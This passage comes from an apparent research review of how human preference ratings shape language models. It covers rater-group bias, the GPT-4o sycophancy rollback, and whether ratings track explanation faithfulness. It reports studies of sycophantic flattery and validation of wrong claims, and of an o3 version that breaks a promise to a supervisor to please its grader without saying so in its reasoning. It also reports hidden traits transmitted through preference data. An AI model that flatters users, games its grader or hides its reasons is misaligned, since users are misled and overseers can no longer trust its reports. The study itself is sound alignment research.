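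They did not train a model. Preference training doesn't usually discard every answer except the winner, since a close second should earn almost as high a reward. But optimisation can have a similar effect by exaggerating even a slight preference between two acceptable explanations.

Chua and colleagues argue that recruiting a more varied pool won't solve this by itself, because the developer may still combine everyone's judgements into one training target. That seems right, since ratings from a pool with equal numbers of Malaysians from the peninsula and from Borneo could still produce a model that almost always gives the same explanation. Letting raters mark two answers as equally acceptable would at least record that the choice between them didn't matter much.

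### Do a group's other traits come along?

So far the models have been scored on what the raters judged. It would be more worrying if training on a group's ratings also taught a model things those raters never judged, such as their political opinions or how they structure an explanation, because a developer could check the ratings for one bias and miss another.

Ali and colleagues tested this by scoring each model on the scale for which its raters' scores had not been used. The models trained on women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Toxicity did not differ significantly between the models in the political comparison (p = 0.50) or the ethnic one (p = 0.88).

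The nonsignificant results for politics and ethnicity are informative, although such results can simply mean that an experiment was too small. When Ali and colleagues trained models on the whole pool's emotional awareness ratings, emotional awareness rose by 0.083 and toxicity fell by about 0.146. If the group gaps in emotional awareness had carried over to toxicity in the same proportion, the liberal and White models would have been about 0.08 to 0.09 less toxic than their counterparts. That difference would have been larger than any group effect in the study, so the models seem to have learned fairly narrow differences from these groups.

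The researchers also gave the models 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two copies of the same model, each trained on a different group's ratings, sometimes differed by two or three points, but which group's copy scored higher varied from model to model. Averaged over the seven models, the gap was less than one point in each of the three comparisons.

*Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment by Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford. They tested whether ordinary human ratings of answers on neutral subjects could pass on cultural quirks from the raters' countries. They used PRISM conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversies, and took about 600 pairs of answers each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They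 then used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model.

They compared the writing of the American and British copies on 30 neutral prompts, using 22 features such as sentence length and punctuation. Three features differed reliably, but by small amounts (at most about a quarter of a standard deviation). The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. A program that tried to identify the copy from these features was right 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because 150 of the 290 texts were American.

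Of these differences, the one in colon use is perhaps the most related to explanation style, since colons often introduce a reason or a list. But testing 22 features should produce about one false positive, and several texts came from each prompt, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

Shethia and the colleague also compared the four copies' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in each country. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion (a similarity of about 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). If opinions had carried over from the raters, each copy should have been closest to its own country. The American and British copies appeared to have an "own-country advantage" of about 0.02, and the Chilean and Mexican copies a disadvantage, but four identical models would have shown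 the same pattern. None of these four advantages or disadvantages differed reliably from zero.

This null result doesn't rule much out. The model was tiny, 600 pairs is very little data, and participants in each country had written their own questions, so the copies learned from different questions as well as different people's ratings. The post warns that there is "plenty" of room for confounders and random noise.

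Experiments with AI judges show that preference data can in principle carry hidden traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge model with a bias towards a particular animal labelled pairs of neutral answers, and training on those labels shifted another model's choice of favourite animal. With DPO, the effect was strongest for cats and lions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who selected preference pairs that looked unrelated to a trait but taught it to a model through DPO. This worked even when the model came from a different family. One trait in the newer experiments was always agreeing with the user.

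These researchers gave the judge a strong bias or searched for the pairs that carried the most information about a trait. Ratings from a human group contain a much weaker signal, mixed with the disagreement that Krippendorff's alpha measures. It may also be hard to predict from a group's opinions how training on one of its preferences will change a model's other answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they mostly resembled each other and had no clear political lean.

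### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measured how models explained their answers or whether those explanations were faithful. Toxicity and emotional awareness are properties of an answer's tone and content, and a model can become more considerate without changing how it gives reasons.

*PRISM-X* (2026) shows that training models on people's ratings can change the length and specificity of their replies, which both matter for explanations. The trained models' first replies were 71 characters longer on average and scored 0.46 points higher for specificity on a scale from 1 to 10. They were also slightly more sycophantic. But the study compares models with and without this training, so it doesn't show whether ratings from women or Black raters would lengthen explanations more than other people's ratings.

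Ali and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could retrain the pairs of models and run the cue test on them. Gaps of 3 to 5 points would be hard to detect. The researchers would need about 1,100 changed answers from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an acknowledgement rate of 20% from one of 25%, and they would need several times as many questions if the cue changed only some of the answers.

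## When ratings come from users: ChatGPT's April 2025 update

Most of the raters described so far worked for pay, often on questions that meant little to them. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, rate answers to their own questions by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Within days OpenAI withdrew the updated model because it was too flattering.

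### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, describes the update as an adjustment to the model's default personality. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, adds that the update combined several changes, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

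The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

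Users therefore influenced the update twice, since their ratings helped train the model and their reactions helped get it released. If users tend to like agreement, a trial that measures what they like will count excessive agreement as an improvement.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The April account calls its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Neither account measures the change or compares old and new explanations. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

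OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to invite volunteers to try some models early. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to offer several default personalities because one could not suit 500 million weekly users.

### How far OpenAI blames the ratings

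OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The ratings may not have been entirely new, since OpenAI's April account mentions them as part of how it normally shapes its models.

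An example with invented weights, since OpenAI has not published its own, shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the main signal but 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the flattering answer's total is 0.14 lower than the plain one's (0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14). If the split is 60% to 40%, its total is 0.02 higher. Under the opening section's formula, with β = 0.1 and even starting odds, this change would raise flattering answers from 20% to 55% of outputs, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

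Other developers have had similar trouble with users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions. Under the strongest version of the training, the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users had often given that reaction to affectionate farewells. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model that predicted thumbs-up clicks therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. In both cases, the bias came partly from when people click, and their clicks may not match what they would choose in a side-by-side comparison.

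Memory is another possible cause of the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later evidence makes this explanation more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a short profile of a fictional user immediately before that user's message. Without any further training, the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini.

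### A stake in the answer

Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has a personal stake in the answer, unlike a paid rater. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Some used a sycophantic version that affirmed what they had done, and the others used a version that didn't. People rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. It was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Training on such ratings could therefore change the reasons a model gives as well as the warmth of its tone.

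The personal stake may not have caused the preference. In a second experiment, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and rated an answer from that person's point of view. They also rated sycophantic answers 9% higher. The experiments differed in other ways, but a paid rater who imagines being the user may reward affirmation about as much as the user would.

Users may also dislike being corrected more than they like being flattered. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested whether it kept to correct answers when a simulated user pushed back. The model was 82% accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to be strongly sycophantic. About 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the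 accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

If that pattern holds generally, training on user ratings would make a model less likely to become blunter, but not much more likely to become more flattering. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. A large company could detect much smaller preferences in its training data.

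Users often can't check an explanation, either. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a chatbot correctly told a novice that their theory about a machine-learning problem was mistaken. The novice, still convinced the theory was right, ignored the advice and rated the chatbot unreliable. Training on a thumbs-down from this person would have discouraged a model from giving a correct explanation.

Paying people to rate answers doesn't by itself solve this problem. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared untrained raters with two trained annotators who looked for endorsement in emotional-support replies. The untrained raters noticed only 60% of the endorsement that both annotators marked. They also found friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed the user more and offered fewer new perspectives on the situation. Paid raters without relevant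 training may have less at stake than users but be no better at spotting the problem.

### Sycophancy in paid and unpaid ratings

Researchers had found signs of sycophancy in paid ratings well before the GPT-4o update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those choices, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

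Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a good explanation could outscore flattery, using 266 common misconceptions and the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the test tough by using the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each sycophantic answer.

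Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. As Sharma and colleagues point out, these workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, which should have made their judgements more reliable. Users who believed them might have done worse.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, but best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced other kinds. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source.

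Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so the newer study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table shows how often the answer that raters preferred was more, equally or less validating than the alternative. The gap is the "more" column minus the "less" column, and the last column gives the gap for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid.

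| Dataset | Raters | More | Equal | Less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| LMArena | Real users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, real users and crowdworkers seem about equally keen on validation. Leaving out ties, LMArena's visitors and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers both preferred the more validating answer 59% of the time. But on invalid moral claims, where validation is least appropriate, LMArena's visitors favoured it far more than either group of recruited raters. As the claims became more consequential, the visitors' preference for validation grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowdworkers' preference shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

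One would expect this if having a stake in the answer matters, but the three datasets also contain different questions and answers. The figures for invalid moral claims may rest on few comparisons, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues required a minimum of only 100. With 100 comparisons, LMArena's +23.4 would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and note that much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. But they did not train a model on the ratings. Under the opening section's formula, with β = 0.1 and even starting odds, a 59% preference would lead a trained model to give the more validating answer about 97% of the time. A model that learns to agree from mostly valid claims might also agree with invalid ones.

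A sycophantic answer usually comes with reasons, and these can hide why the model agreed with the user. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes supported one answer and then abruptly switched to the user's. Less often, models invented facts or made mathematical errors that supported the user's answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text, and found that their reasoning and answers were usually either both sycophantic or both not. The average gap between the two rates was only 1.39 percentage points in single exchanges. But this measure counts an explanation as faithful if it argues for the same wrong answer the model gives, even if it doesn't admit that the user's opinion prompted that answer.

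### Fitting models to a group's opinions

If some groups welcome agreement more than others, a model fitted to one group might become more sycophantic than one fitted to another. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They fitted four small open models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status.

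The training data came from opinion surveys, so nobody in these groups rated an AI answer. Zhao and colleagues had a language model turn each survey question into a chat message and write replies defending the survey options. For each group, they treated a reply defending its most common opinion as the chosen answer and a reply defending another opinion as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model for each group, with up to 28,170 pairs per group. They also tried training on the chosen replies alone, and telling the model which group its user belonged to.

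To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the models 200 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how strongly it validated the author, how much it hedged and how fully it accepted the author's account. They also asked factual questions to see whether the models would adopt a user's mistaken belief or abandon a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?"

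The clearest difference was between the Democratic and Republican copies. After DPO, validation averaged 2.93 for the Democratic copies and 2.66 for the Republican ones, a gap of 0.27 points. The gap ranged from 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 for OLMo-3-7B. Compared with the original models, validation rose for the Democratic copies by about as much as it fell for the Republican ones. But the Democratic copies gave way less often on facts, changing a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the Republican copies. It would therefore be misleading to call either set "more sycophantic" overall.

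The validation gap may also reflect the opinions in the training data more than a tendency to please. One man posted that he had left work for five hours because his grandmother was in hospital, and that his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A Democratic copy excused him and suggested that his employer might have staffing problems, while a Republican copy cited workplace policies. The copies gave different kinds of reasons, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that each may simply have applied the values it had learned.

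The training method affected hedging much more than politics affected validation. Training only on the chosen replies produced an average hedging score of 1.93, compared with 3.33 after DPO. The researchers trained each copy only once and, like Ali and colleagues, had no copies fitted to random groups of people for comparison.

### Learning what the grader wants

Zhao and colleagues put a group's opinions directly into the training data. A model could also learn a more general strategy, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its users or developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in OpenAI's o3. They used versions from four stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

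They changed each version's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred double ones. Another copy read the reverse. If X is one of the two styles, the measure compares

$$\text{rate of X when the grader wants X and users don't} - \text{rate of X when users want X and the grader doesn't}$$

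A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The conflict is essential, because a model that hears only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it. The researchers made the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws in place of users. (They averaged the results on a log-odds scale so that common and rare styles would count equally.)

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, showed much less change. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if those preferences were reversed.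 An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

The experiment shows that the models were sensitive to what they believed the grader would reward. Because the grader in these documents was an automated program that scored code, the experiment doesn't show how the makeup of a human rater pool affects models. Testing that would require giving copies of a model conflicting beliefs about which kinds of explanation different groups of raters prefer and whose ratings count.

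The models also didn't always mention the grader when they acted to please it. In tests designed to reveal this behaviour, without the invented documents, Højmark and colleagues found that an early and a late version reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted it in 39 to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to please the grader without mentioning it in its reasoning.

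## Do people's ratings of an explanation track its faithfulness?

If raters tended to prefer faithful explanations, training on their ratings would make models' explanations better match the reasoning behind their answers, and which raters a developer hired would matter less. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Raters might still favour faithful explanations by accident, for instance if a model's actual reasoning is usually easier to follow than made-up reasoning. To find out, researchers have to measure approval and faithfulness on the same explanations. Few have done this, and they disagree about how to measure faithfulness.

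### Predicting a model's other answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that an explanation should help people predict how a model will answer related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

The researchers had language models write related questions for each explanation. Workers on Mechanical Turk then read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and judged what the explanation implied about each related question. If it implied nothing, the researchers left that question out. Finally, they put the remaining questions to the model and calculated

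$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer}}{\text{questions the explanation lets the reader predict}}$$

Suppose a model's explanation says that "all birds can fly." Readers predict that the model will say sparrows, owls, penguins and ostriches can fly, but it says so only for sparrows and owls. Two of the four predictions are correct, so the explanation's precision is 50%. A question about bats wouldn't count, because the explanation covers only birds.

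A plausible explanation can be imprecise. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and many avoid pork. This sounds sensible, but GPT-4 contradicted it by saying that pork belly is not hard to find there. An absurd explanation can also be precise. In an example from the task's instructions, a robot says that bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can. This explanation is precise if the robot also says that pigs can use chopsticks.

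On multi-step yes-or-no reasoning questions, precision averaged 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations' plausibility, meaning their factual correctness and logical coherence. They compared four explanations for each question, two from each model, and found an average correlation of only 0.012 between plausibility and precision. The correlation between raters' plausibility scores was 0.39, so people agreed to some extent about what was plausible.

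For preference training, it helps to turn a correlation $r$ into a choice between two explanations. If both scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the better-liked explanation is also the more faithful one is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.012 gives 50.4%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. The researchers argue that noise can't explain the result, but the figure of 0.39 concerns only the plausibility ratings, and the precision scores are noisy too. The researchers generated ten related questions per explanation, and readers could predict an answer to a little under 60% of them, which left about six to score each explanation on. With so few questions, the score of an explanation with a true precision of 80% would often be off by 16 points. The four kinds of explanation differed by only about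 7 points on average, so noise could easily have hidden a modest correlation.

### Comparing what happens inside the model

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, reached a more encouraging result with a method called activation patching. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The researchers recorded them while the model read a question. They then changed a few words so that the correct answer changed, for example by turning blue curtains red, and ran the model again. During this run, they copied in one activation from the first run and measured how far this restored the probability of the model's original output. A large recovery means that the activation mattered to that output.

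Repeating this for each layer of the model and each word from the change onwards produces a map of what mattered. The researchers made one map for the answer and one for the explanation, and their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two. The score is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and about 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

This score measures whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same parts of the model's processing, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation's content is accurate. In one example, a sentence described two girls in a room with blue curtains, and the model had to decide whether it followed that the curtains were red. It correctly answered that it didn't, but gave the false explanation that the sentence contained no information about the curtains' colour. That explanation still scored 0.74.

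GPT-4o, not people, rated these explanations. It scored each one −1, 0 or 1 on six criteria, such as clarity and detail, with reference explanations for comparison. One criterion was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o had no way to check. Yeo and colleagues relied on earlier work in which AI and human judgements of plausibility agreed well.

Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on both datasets in the study. The task in one is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other, ComVE, to pick the statement that defies common sense. But the study covered only six models, all versions of Google's Gemma 2, and the correlation appears to be calculated from one data point per model. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. The researchers urge caution because of the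 small sample.

Another difference is that the 2023 study compares explanations of the same question, while the other compares models. Larger and better-trained models may write clearer explanations and also score higher for faithfulness, which would produce a correlation across models even if clarity and faithfulness were unrelated among explanations of a single question. Preference training also compares explanations of the same question, so the near-zero result from 2023 is more relevant here, despite its noise.

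### Single steps and retrained models

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), a later study with human raters, found a weak relationship between ratings and faithfulness. It examined individual reasoning steps in small open models. The researchers adjusted a model's parameters to make it "unlearn" the content of one step, then had it answer the question directly. If its original answer became much less likely, they inferred that the model had relied on that content.

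Fifteen graduate students who knew the field rated how well 100 of these steps supported the model's answer. The correlation between their ratings and the drop in the answer's probability when a step was removed was 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the answer more likely. The higher figure probably overstates how well ratings track faithfulness, because the exclusion drops any step that looked supportive but worked against the answer. Only one student rated each step, so the ratings were also noisy.

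If a correlation of 0.15 held for two explanations of the same question, raters would choose the more faithful one about 55% of the time. If they were responding to faithfulness itself, the opening section's formula, with β = 0.1 and even starting odds, implies that the trained model would give the more faithful explanation about 87% of the time. But raters can't see faithfulness, so they must be responding to something that sometimes accompanies it, such as a step's relevance to the answer. Training would then favor relevant steps, even if the model didn't use them.

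*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used DPO to train models towards explanations that relied on the same parts of the question as their answers did. Three graduate students then rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 afterwards. Training barely lowered the ratings, but the raters gave almost every explanation full marks, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

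### Does preference training work against faithfulness?

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training models to give plausible explanations "could potentially be at odds" with faithful self-explanation. In their view, models are trained this way because they learn to produce humanlike explanations from human writing, and preference training then rewards answers that seem coherent to a human evaluator. The paper does not test this argument with an experiment.

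Such a conflict requires raters to prefer the less faithful explanation more often than not. A correlation near zero doesn't establish this, because if plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated, choosing plausible explanations should leave average faithfulness about the same. Raters could prefer the less faithful explanation in particular cases, such as when they choose neat arithmetic over an honest "I followed your accountant", but none of the correlations above is negative.

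Comparisons of models before and after instruction training also give little support to the stronger version of the argument. Gemma 2 models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher for faithfulness than versions trained only to predict text. On ComVE, the score rose from −0.06 to 0.44 for the smallest model and from 0.39 to 0.51 for the largest. However, instruction training includes more than preference training, and the researchers gave only the untuned models worked examples in the prompt.

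More recently, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured faithfulness at several training stages of Olmo 3, an open model. It found signs that faithfulness may increase during the stages after initial text prediction. This finding doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings either, and a later section describes training that made explanations less faithful.

The weaker version of the argument still holds. Raters' approval gives a developer no good reason to expect faithful explanations, so if faithfulness improves during training, something else may be responsible. Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had no agreed way to measure faithfulness, which remains a serious obstacle.

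### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Yeo and colleagues also scored the same six models with two older methods. The first inserts an extra adjective or adverb into the question. If this changes the answer, the explanation must mention the new word to count as faithful. The second, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The table shows the scores on ComVE, multiplied by 100. "Tuned" means trained to follow instructions.

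| Gemma 2 model | Inserted word | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 17 | 82 | −6 |
| 2 billion, tuned | 28 | 98 | 44 |
| 9 billion | 23 | 47 | 24 |
| 9 billion, tuned | 78 | 91 | 40 |
| 27 billion | 24 | 82 | 39 |
| 27 billion, tuned | 81 | 76 | 51 |

The largest tuned model has the most faithful explanations according to two of the methods and the second least faithful according to CC-SHAP. Across the six models, activation patching has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the inserted-word test but only 0.26 with CC-SHAP. A researcher who used the same models and explanations but measured faithfulness with CC-SHAP could therefore have found a much weaker relationship between plausibility and faithfulness, or none.

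The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. The inserted-word test counts an explanation as faithful if the new word doesn't change the answer, so it partly measures how stable the model's answers are. A model could also pass by copying the whole question into its explanation. The unlearning study found similar disagreement when it compared its method with an older one, in which researchers add a mistake to the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. On one dataset, Phi-3 ranked last of four models under unlearning (22% of its explanations counted as faithful) and first under the older method (50%). Adding a mistake tests whether the model uses its written reasoning, while unlearning tests whether it uses the knowledge expressed in that reasoning.

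*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with tests that alter the question. A model may answer differently from one run to the next, or because someone removed a comma. It may also answer from memory after the researchers have deleted the relevant words. These effects can all change the score while revealing little about the explanation.

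*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) concludes that many explanations that omit a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, which makes even the cue test less clear-cut. The researchers sampled several explanations for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the rate at which a small Gemma model acknowledged it approached 90% with 16 samples. But users normally see only one explanation, and extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

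There are no known correct answers to check these methods against. Sun (2026) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, that no single measure is enough for every task. Any claim about whether ratings track faithfulness should therefore specify the measure used, since a different measure may give a different answer.

### Evidence from newer models

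Most of the results so far come from models that are now several generations old. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 more recent ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a refined version of the prediction test. They took pairs of similar cases from real datasets, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Five AI models then predicted how the tested model would answer the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

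$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how models decide. The explanations were much less helpful for moral dilemmas (6% on average) than for diabetes diagnosis (43%).

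Most of the benefit didn't depend on a model explaining itself, though. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, predictions improved 88 to 95% as much. The models may reason alike, but a sensible explanation from any capable model would have helped the predictors nearly as much. Models' own explanations had a small but consistent advantage, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning.

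About 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle that one shouldn't actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men. A rater who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 followed the principle.

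*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test that did involve people, in which 28 volunteers tried to predict the behavior of the older GPT-4. Explanations raised their confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions again. Still, people might well rate an explanation highly because they feel it has helped them, even if it has barely improved their predictions.

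The result also depended on how the researchers created the related questions. Accuracy rose by 6 points when they added background facts to the original question and fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions.

Cue tests have also become more demanding. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings, for instance before a question about a county vote on resettling refugees. When an answer followed those leanings, they checked whether the model's reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, and didn't count a mere mention of the user's politics.

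All 15 models admitted tailoring more often when the information was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, such as an email search. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also admitted it more often when they had a plain summary of the user's views than when they had to infer those views from raw emails or notes. A single faithfulness score for a model may therefore not show large differences between situations. A second AI judge found more admissions for every model, so the scores also depend on the judge.

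Mayne and colleagues expect cue tests to become less useful because stronger models are seldom misled by planted hints. That may be true of hints towards a wrong answer, but the models in this study still followed the user's leanings in about half of the cases the researchers counted. Gema and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the answers, so we don't know whether raters would have rewarded the admissions or found them off-putting.

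### Whose ratings?

None of these studies compared different groups of raters. The judgements came from Mechanical Turk workers, graduate students, a few volunteers and, in some cases, AI models. Nobody has reported whether approval tracks faithfulness better among older people, experts or people from a particular country.

An overall correlation near zero could hide such differences. Suppose the correlation were 0.2 in one group of raters and −0.2 in another of the same size. The first group would pick the more faithful of two explanations about 56% of the time and the second about 44%, so a developer could push a model toward more or less faithful explanations by changing the mix of raters. There is no evidence of such a split, but the existing studies could not have found one.

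Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical language in a medical explanation may convince a lay reader, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Doctors' ratings should therefore favour medically sound explanations, but a sound explanation may still be unfaithful. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from the number of days since a patient's last appointment but cites blood tests and hormone levels as its reasons. A physician might find these reasons more reassuring than a lay reader would, because they fit medical knowledge.

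## Raters who could not check the answer: a disputed experiment

Raters can't see whether an explanation is faithful, and often they can't tell whether the answer is right either, because checking takes time, knowledge or a source that they don't have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that such raters can teach a model to be convincing instead of correct. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model.) Other researchers later found serious problems with the main experiment.

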